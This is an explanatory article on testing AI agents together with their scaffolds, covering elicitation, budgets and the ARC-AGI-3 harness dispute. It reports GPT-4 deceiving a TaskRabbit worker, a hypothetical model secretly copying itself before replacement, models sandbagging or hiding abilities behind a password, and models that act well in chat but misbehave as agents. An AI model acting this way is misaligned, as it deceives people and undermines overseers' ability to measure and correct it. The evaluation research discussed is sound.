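# Evaluating AI agents as whole systems, with their scaffolds and tools

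## What a scaffold is and why evaluators test the whole agent

An AI agent is a language model running inside software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it take actions. The model is the trained neural network alone, which takes in text or images and returns output. The scaffold supplies the model's prompts and tools, controls how much of the run so far the model receives, and ends the run. Evaluators have to choose or build a scaffold before they can test what a model can do, and their choice affects the score. Elicitation is work done after training to bring out a model's abilities, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computing power per attempt, or fine-tuning (a further, much smaller round of training). Under-elicitation is testing a model in a setup so weak that the score understates what it can do.

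Two organisations shaped much of the current practice. METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both hold that a serious test of a model must run it as a well-built agent.

### One task through the loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug that makes one of a program's tests fail. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools (say, a command line and a file editor) and the format for requesting them. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning and a command to run the tests. So far the model has only produced text. The scaffold's code extracts the command, runs it on an isolated computer, adds the resulting error message to the history and calls the model again. Over the next few calls, the model returns a command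 to open the file named in the error, then an edit, then a command to rerun the tests. The edit fixes the first failure but causes a second, so the loop repeats a few more times. Once all the tests pass, the model returns a command to submit, and the scaffold stops and sends the files to the scorer.

The scaffold's developers make a decision at nearly every step of this process. They choose what the first prompt explains, which tools exist, whether the model requests them in plain text or through a special syntax, and what happens when a command hangs or prints ten thousand lines. When METR (2024) ran an open-source agent for comparison, the agent performed very poorly until METR's staff added time limits and cut long outputs short. Developers also choose how many options the agent considers. METR's most elaborate scaffold of that period had the model propose eight actions at every step and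 took the one that a second model, trained on human ratings, scored highest. Developers also set the budget, decide whether to tell the model about it, and decide what to do when the history grows too long for the model to read. Many scaffolds now use compaction, which replaces the older part of the run with a summary.

*RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control simulated robots, gives a current example of these choices. Claude models run in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, their makers' own scaffolds. All use the highest available reasoning effort and compaction with a custom prompt. An episode ends when the agent declares the task done or runs out of simulation steps or clock time. GPT-6 Astra performed best, but strictly that result applies to GPT-6 Astra in Codex under those limits.

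Suppose the same model is given the same bug but allowed only one reply. Someone pastes in the program and the error message, and the model's first corrected version is final. If the mistake is visible in the pasted text, a good model may well fix it, but it can't open a file that nobody pasted or find out that its fix broke a different test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bare model turns one string of text into another, which is poorly suited to work that has several parts, needs trial and error, runs for a long time or depends on stored memories. A model with no means of acting cannot do some tasks at all, such as playing Minecraft or running a chemical synthesis, however much it knows about them.

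### How the practice developed

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early and well-known test of a model as an agent. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR. ARC put the model in what OpenAI called a "simple read-execute-print loop", in which it could run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust, and found that it could not. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which could handle longer contexts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version.

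In the same exercise, GPT-4 famously got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to have a vision impairment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a human helper acted as the model's browser, and the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and suggested hiring someone. In effect, a person was part of the scaffold and contributed part of the plan. The 2023 tests therefore contained both of the errors that later guidance tries to prevent. The setup was too weak to support a negative finding, and the model got so much help that a positive finding is hard to credit to it.

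OpenAI also wrote in that report that developers deploy models as part of complex systems and that testers should examine them in context. One of its outside testers connected GPT-4 to five tools, including a literature search, a molecule database and a synthesis planner. With these tools, GPT-4 started from a harmless leukaemia drug and found alternative compounds that a customer could buy.

In March 2024 METR published a set of tasks, software for running them, guidelines for elicitation and an example protocol, all labelled version 0.1. The guidelines require an agent that can at least reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and cope with tasks longer than its context. METR advised evaluators with several versions of a scaffold to use the one that performs best. It also proposed a procedure for separating failures that someone could easily fix from failures that reflect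 a real limit. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by its own method, and it called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

AISI brought the approach into a government's routine testing. Its first technical report (AISI, 2024) covered publicly available models, which the institute ran in a scaffold with a Python interpreter, a command shell and file editing. For the harder hacking challenges, it built a separate scaffold with the dedicated software that human competitors use. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the institute ran the tests in April 2024 and released its testing platform, Inspect, as open-source software in the same period so that other evaluators could run agents in the same way.

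AISI still used simpler tests. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call question-and-answer sets the institute's broadest and quickest tool, but say they would always combine them with other methods, such as longer tasks or controlled trials with people, for a full assessment. They also found that different models respond to different techniques, so each model needs its own elicitation. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed scaffolding among the institute's methods and acknowledged that AISI had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor would. The following month, AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds from outsiders, which suggests it took this shortfall seriously.

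The next step was to make elicitation experiments more rigorous. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published after the institute changed its name in 2025, describes existing methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Its checklist includes setting a baseline, choosing a type of analysis, running a pilot and reporting which techniques worked and which failed.

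By July 2026 the idea had reached international guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which says outside evaluators should run elicitation experiments or risk badly misjudging a model. It does not cover agent tests, because designing scaffolds and isolated test environments raises further questions. For agent tests, it refers readers to other sources, including METR's example protocol, an early working draft released more than two years earlier. Official guidance is therefore less settled for testing agents than for running question sets.

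### The reasons for testing a strengthened model

METR gives three risk-based reasons for actively eliciting a model's abilities, although it would be simpler to test the model exactly as the developer supplies it. First, other people may modify the model. If the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), a thief takes them, or employees can alter the model, someone can fine-tune it for the very task that the evaluator found it bad at. Second, even if the weights are secure, a widely deployed model has many users who try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what the cleverest of them will find. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that kind of gaming harder.

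AISI emphasizes how scores are used after the evaluation. Officials and companies compare them with risk thresholds, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the model is weak or the setup is poor. If they mistake the effect of a poor setup for a weak model, they will underestimate the risk.

These are good reasons to use a strong agent when estimating how bad things could get, but they carry less weight when estimating what an ordinary user will achieve. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen acknowledge that AISI would ideally repeat elicitation for each kind of user, with only the tools that user could realistically get. In practice, AISI does it once with everything that might help, and they call the resulting upper bound a compromise. Elicitation can also go too far. They point out that a prompt containing the correct answer will produce a perfect score, which is no guide to how the agent would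 do on new questions. Evaluators therefore usually improve the agent on one set of tasks, the development set, and score it on a separate test set.

### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

To support its case, AISI cites research in its protocol showing that elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute (the computation used to train it) by five to twenty. The research group Epoch AI gives the same range at the top of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, its web summary of the December 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues.

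To compare improvements on very different tests, Davidson and colleagues defined a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C from p to p*, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique. Their figure for agents comes from HumanEval, a programming test, on which GPT-3.5 inside an agent scaffold that explores many possible actions beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt containing a few solved examples. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's gain was more than ten. The scaffold also used about eighty times as much computation to produce its answers.

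That is the only number for scaffolds in the study's summary table, because there was too little data on the two other scaffolds listed. Another estimate for the same agent, on a question-answering test, was about 400 and was based on two data points. Most of the evidence behind the famous range therefore concerns teaching models to use tools, improving prompts, choosing among many candidate answers, and cleaning fine-tuning data, rather than scaffolds. Results also varied with the task. A model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system gained more than a factor of twenty on factual questions but nothing significant on translation. The study reports that most techniques beat a fivefold increase and some beat a twentyfold one.

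Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other researchers' published results, not experiments of their own. They express little confidence in any single estimate but consider the whole set informative. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and when they repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting with more recent models, the gains were smaller. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* reports that the data were insufficient to extend the analysis into a trend. In METR's own experiments with GPT-4, three months after the study, better scaffolds produced only a modest gain, which was not statistically significant. The range is decent early evidence that a bare model's score can be far too low, but it doesn't provide a factor for correcting scores in 2026.

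### Safety and the limits of asking

Everything so far concerns capability, meaning what a system can do. Safety also depends on propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A popular way to measure propensity is to describe a situation to a model and ask how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to reflect how an agent built on the same model behaves.

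They illustrate the gap with a model that is about to be replaced by a successor. In the questionnaire version, the model is told in a short text that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. In the agent's version, the input is a messy workspace containing colleagues' lunch plans, a fire safety policy, chatter about a rival laboratory's paper, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade and a file on how to update deployed models. Nobody mentions a dilemma, so the agent would have to put the facts together itself, and copying itself would be one of thousands of things it might do next.

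Questionnaires and agents differ in more than their inputs. A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options, while an agent builds long sequences out of small steps, each of which may look harmless. An agent also gets feedback and adjusts to it, so a problem may appear only after many rounds. The scaffold's prompts and memory also change how the model plans and reasons. Treating questionnaire answers as evidence about agents assumes that none of these differences matters much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption scaffold-generalization.

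The most direct evidence they cite against it comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out inside a scaffold, even without a jailbreak. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard training on human preferences to a misaligned model and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is less direct. For example, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that an agent can do more, so its misbehaviour could do more harm, but not that it is more likely to misbehave.

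Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their reasoning and evidence as preliminary, and they regard the truth of the assumption as an open empirical question. Still, their case is strong enough that anyone who offers questionnaire results as evidence about an agent should give a reason to think the answers carry over to the agent. Their case also raises a problem for agent tests. Once a company sells access to a model, customers can put it into scaffolds that the company neither built nor tested, and good behaviour in one scaffold does not guarantee good behaviour in another.

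## Choosing which agent to test

Since a model's score depends on its scaffold, evaluators need to decide what they want to know before they pick a scaffold. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a capable and determined person could do with a model, so its testers should use the best agent they can obtain. A researcher who wants to know which of two models is better should run both in the same scaffold. A company about to give an agent access to its customer records needs to know how that product behaves, so it should test the agent with the product's own scaffold, tools and permissions.

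A score produced for one of these purposes can mislead when someone uses it for another. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both models ran in the same scaffold, with the same budget and scoring, the four-point gap is evidence about the models, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold optimised for it, the gap is evidence about two complete systems, and we can't tell how much of it comes from the models. They compare this to motor racing, where engineers can test an engine on a bench, but a lap time also depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

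### Matching the agent to a misuser

The best agent for estimating misuse depends on who the misuser is. According to AISI, malicious users differ in their technical skill at applying elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers), and their access to computing power for elaborate methods, such as running several agents together.

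Testers can build each of these into the setup. To estimate what a lone amateur could do, for example, they might take an ordinary commercial agent and have someone with no training in the subject write the prompts and choose among the answers. For a well-funded group, they would bring in specialists, build a custom scaffold with whatever tools the group could buy, and pay for many attempts. If the model fails in the amateur's setup but succeeds in the group's, the danger is still real, but fewer people could cause the harm.

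As the previous section explained, AISI usually tests one strong setup instead of one for each kind of user. Another reason to use an expensive setup, even one few people could afford today, is that AISI thinks elicitation experiments may help with forecasting. What a model can do with a lot of help now may indicate what later models will be able to do.

### Testing a product as people use it

Testers of a product should leave its scaffold unchanged, including the parts that restrict the model. Suppose a coding agent has to ask a person before it runs a command. Without that step, it might delete files that the person would have protected, so a safety result from one setting doesn't apply to the other. Zhu and colleagues add that evaluators must state which tools and outside services count as part of the system. If customers' agents search the live web, the test can include live search, but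 the score will partly depend on that day's search results.

Products also change quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it updated the scaffold of its coding product Codex at the same time. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the new model and scaffold together completed web-browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had in the existing product. A customer gets both improvements and may not care which one did more, but someone comparing the two models can't use the figure because it includes the effect of the new scaffold.

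### ARC-AGI-3: one model, several scores

A dispute in 2026 shows how easily people confuse these purposes. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The agent receives a grid of coloured squares and a set of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with the median for people who completed the level. An agent that finishes every level in no more moves than that median scores 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average person scores about 48% on the public games.

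In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, 2026) describes what the company found when it examined the model's attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and ARC Prize's scaffold discarded that reasoning after each move. On the next turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, so in a long game the model lost its early moves and observations too.

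OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history between moves. The second, compaction, summarises old messages instead of dropping them. With both settings on, the model spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

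Those two scores are comparable because the same model played the same games. The official 7.8% is not comparable with either, because it comes from the Semi-Private set, the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% makes a threefold gain look fivefold. The Decoder made this comparison in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and also compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored on the Semi-Private games. Scores on one set can't easily be converted to the other. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that the public games are harder and that models should do better on the Semi-Private games, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the Semi-Private games.

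In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private games in two scaffolds. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the context features that the model's maker designed, which for GPT-6 Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. However, the model was on its "max" reasoning setting for the 62.7% and on "high" for the 99.9%. To isolate the effect of the scaffold, compare scores at the same setting:

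| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The scaffold makes the least difference at the "max" reasoning setting and the most at "low". The amount of reasoning matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, and at "max" the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Oddly, the model did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may not be meaningful.

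Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had done the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for GPT-6 Astra is 62.7%. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large for about two months, and it is the part that readers can credit to the model.

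### The case for a shared scaffold, and OpenAI's objection

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes that a future system of this kind should succeed under those conditions. A shared interface also lets it compare companies' models directly. ARC Prize tries to test humans and AIs by the same procedure so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. It leaves tools such as code execution off unless it declares otherwise.

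GPT-6 Astra's results give this some support. ARC Prize found that the model kept unusually precise notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. A scaffold that stored everything for the model would make this skill harder to see.

OpenAI objects that the scaffold mismeasures its models because it removes their reasoning after every move. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the history, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way, so the scaffold tests them in conditions they weren't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use its production settings.

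OpenAI gains from this advice, but the advice is sound for anyone asking how OpenAI's products perform. The objection also has some force against ARC Prize's comparison with people, because human players remember why they made their last move and don't have to start each turn with only a list of moves and a few notes. It is less clear that OpenAI's settings make comparisons between companies fairer, since each company manages context in its own way, and some ways may be better than others.

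The Decoder reported that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would exclude scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allow general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that companies would then run under different settings, and considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

After testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize decided to report labeled results from both harnesses, because one is used to compare models under the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well a model does with the context features its maker designed for it. This decision seems right, but the labels have to appear wherever the scores do. ARC Prize's summary table, *Results*, has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no harness labels. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, the same mismatch of harnesses that misled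 the press.

The scores from November 2026 need the same care. The summary table lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026) but scored 70.3% in the Standard harness (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard harness (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), so its 97.72% presumably came from an adapter too.

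Claude Fable 5.2 leads by about nine points under the shared scaffold. With each maker's own context features, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two points, but that is weak evidence of a real difference because the scores come from single runs and are near the top of the scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% can also be fairly compared with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, since both come from the Standard harness. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Claude Fable 5.2's 79% would be wrong, because at least part of that gap comes from the adapter.

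A determined developer could get more out of a model than either harness shows. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold for these games called Schema. In Schema, the model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against what happens when it plays, and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% and 38.3% on the same games in the other two setups.

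Schema had some advantages. Its developers used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and anyone building a scaffold can study the public games beforehand. Both are reasonable when the aim is to find the best a model can do, but they would be unfair in a contest against a model that had only one attempt in the Standard harness.

### When to standardise

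Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold, such as the very simple mini-SWE-agent, usually good enough for comparing models. To find out what the most capable systems can do, it recommends testing leading products such as Claude Code. Both choices take extra engineering work and involve trade-offs, especially in how easily others can reproduce the result.

Epoch AI warns against customising the scaffold for each model in a comparison. Developers can keep adjusting a scaffold until the score on one benchmark rises, without making the agent any better at other work. If they put more effort into one model's scaffold than another's, the scores will also reflect that difference. Zhu and colleagues point out that separately tuned scaffolds turn a comparison of models into a comparison of agents. They don't object to comparing agents, and they regard better planning or memory as a real advance,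 but they think it shouldn't be credited to the model.

Even a shared scaffold can favour some models over others, because results depend heavily on the programming interface through which the scaffold calls the model. Epoch AI cites the company MiniMax, which reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one modelled on OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, the ARC-AGI-3 dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had called GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

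Zhu and colleagues allow for this by asking evaluators to keep conditions identical or functionally equivalent. Evaluators could give every model the same tools, instructions and budget, but call each one through the interface its maker recommends. They would still have to decide whether features such as retained reasoning belong to the model or the scaffold, and report their choice. If they aren't sure their scaffold is fair to every model, they can run all the models in several scaffolds, chosen in advance, and check whether the ranking holds.

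## Building the agent, fixing its failures and setting its budget

After choosing a scaffold, evaluators still have to get the model working well in it. A new model may fail for trivial reasons, such as an unfamiliar tool format, which makes its score too low. METR's 2024 guidelines give a procedure for deciding which problems to fix and when to stop. The procedure aims to estimate what someone could get the model to do with a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work.

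### METR's procedure

Evaluators start by fine-tuning the model at least enough for it to follow instructions and use tools, and they put it in the best scaffold they have. METR published some baseline agents but expected AI companies to have much better ones. The model should do no worse than earlier models at basics such as following the tool format and making a reasonable attempt at the goal. If it does worse, the setup probably needs more work.

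Next, they run the agent on the development set, find the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and run it again. They must deal with every spurious failure, meaning one with an easy fix that would work on almost any task. They must also address every other major type of failure, or at least the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.

A failure is spurious if, for example, a bug cut off part of the task instructions, or the agent submitted its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. When OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's scaffold discarded its model's reasoning, it was in effect arguing that many of the model's failures were spurious.

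A real failure is one with no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in the run. METR also counts a failure as real if a better scaffold might solve it but would take a lot of work to design, so a real failure isn't necessarily a permanent limit of the model.

In a trade-off, an easy fix for one task may make the agent worse at others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but could make it careless on others.

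METR suggests identifying a spurious bad habit by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. The mistakes should also recur and mostly go in the same direction. A line in the prompt may be enough to correct an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are. If an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will use, it probably lacks the skill to estimate them.

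Evaluators then score the agent on the test set. They still correct spurious failures at this stage, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching it and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. They don't correct real failures. For trade-offs, they decide during development whether to patch them wherever they appear or to improve the agent once and accept the failures that remain. If they decided after seeing the test results, they could classify failures to get the score they wanted.

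They also read the transcript (the full log) of every test run that scored below the maximum and write down why the agent failed, so an outsider can check the classifications. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, and found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually entered its apology in the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A table of success rates would count these refusals as ordinary failures, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task.

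METR lists other warning signs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. If excluding or rerunning some attempts substantially lowers the overall score, the evaluators may be manipulating the result. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities unless it receives a password. A thorough procedure should produce the same score with or without the password.

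Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy change that would predictably improve the agent's performance by a lot. They can't rule out a large gain, since another team might try a hundred ideas and succeed with one. Ideally, a second team later tests the declaration by trying to beat their score.

METR called some of its recommendations guesses, including these categories. It had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall naturally into these three groups or that they respond to fixes as it expected. AISI's transcripts contain many failures that look spurious, but AISI didn't test which of them would disappear with different prompts or a different scaffold.

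METR's current practice is simpler. It now reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes at a stated rate, such as 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. The scaffold may be METR's own or a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex, which the next section compares. Staff then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about a thousand runs, and check for cheating and for budgets that were too small. This takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks and some tasks need repairs. The description still includes a development set and spurious failures, but no trade-off category or closing declaration.

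### Which score to report

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks and succeeds at 8, a score of 40%. The evaluators read the 12 failures and find that 5 are spurious because a bug crashed the file editor. They fix the bug and rerun those 5 tasks. The agent succeeds at 3 of them, which raises the score to 55%. If the evaluators had counted all 5 as successes without rerunning them, the score would have been 65%.

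The 40% is the setup's success rate with the bug in it, which matters to a company that was about to release exactly that setup. The 55% is the best estimate of how the model performs in a working scaffold, so it is the figure to use for comparing models. The 65% is the highest success rate that fixing the bug could have produced in these 20 runs. An evaluator who can't rerun the tests can use it to check whether the bug could be hiding a dangerous ability. If even 65% is below the danger threshold, the bug doesn't change the conclusion. All three figures have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, because 20 runs is a small sample.

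Rerunning only the failures can inflate a score. It is fair after a random crash, because the agent never got a proper attempt. But suppose an agent succeeded in eight of 20 runs and failed the others because it submitted answers without checking them. It probably skipped the check in some of the successful runs too and got lucky. Evaluators who reran only the failures would keep those lucky successes and give the unlucky runs a second chance. It would be better to fix the agent and repeat all 20 runs.

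### How much the budget matters

Some failures disappear if the agent gets more time to work. Evaluators usually limit a run by its number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The budget normally covers both the tokens read and the tokens written. A scaffold sends the history to the model again at every step, so a long run can use millions of tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran AISI's broadest study of the effect, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results on two sets of hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions. On the five main benchmarks, they used compaction to keep long runs going and a ReAct scaffold, a simple design in which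 the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget above the usual level on those five benchmarks. Where published budgets vary, the usual level is the highest of them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
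| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks. The software gains are small largely because the usual budgets are already big. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on budgets, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. These results are compatible, but a claim about the effect of raising a budget means little without the starting budget.

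On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of only 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and an agent answering a medical question has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the AI model that graded the answers might also have caused the plateau, so it doesn't prove that models have reached their limit in medicine.

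In hacking tests, a small budget can hide abilities that matter for safety. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost more. Still, a serious attacker could easily afford runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, which cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

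Small token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI found that in hacking and software tasks, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Time horizons therefore depend heavily on the budget. For the best models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on its hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

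The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. This shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

### Choosing a budget

AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots success against the number of tokens used, instead of a single score. Evaluators can draw the curve without running a separate experiment for each budget by letting every attempt run up to the largest budget and recording how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at a given number of tokens is the fraction of attempts that had succeeded by then. If 5 of 20 attempts succeed within 1 million tokens and 8 within 10 million, the curve rises from 25% to 40% between those points.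 This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may be false if the scaffold shows the model its remaining budget.

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to points per tenfold increase in budget. Suppose a score rises from 60% to 63% over that doubling. Dividing 3 by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) gives 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

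Irregular also proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 20 attempts with a small budget cost $40 and produce one success, or $40 per success. With a larger budget, the 20 attempts cost $200 and produce eight successes, at $25 each. With an even larger one, they cost $500 and produce ten, at $50 each. AISI found that cost per success fell and then rose in this way on difficult tasks. Past a certain point, many of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake.

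AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. That budget is useful for estimating whether an attack would be worth the money, but it may understate what a model can do. In the invented example, the agent misses two of the ten successes at that budget. Evaluators looking for the upper limit should keep raising the budget until the capability curve flattens, if they can afford to.

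They can also divide a budget among several shorter attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts solved 61% of tasks, compared with 42% for one long attempt with the same total budget. On FrontierMath the difference was only about 3 points, and some of the newest models did better with one long attempt. Reaching 61% in practice would require someone to recognise the right answer among the ten.

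### Telling the agent whether it is right

The same issue arises when an agent can submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in each attempt. In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the scaffold gave the agent feedback on each answer (a score on HealthBench, and right or wrong on the others). In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it on Humanity's Last Exam, and 16 and 13 on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback made no significant difference to success on the other three benchmarks.

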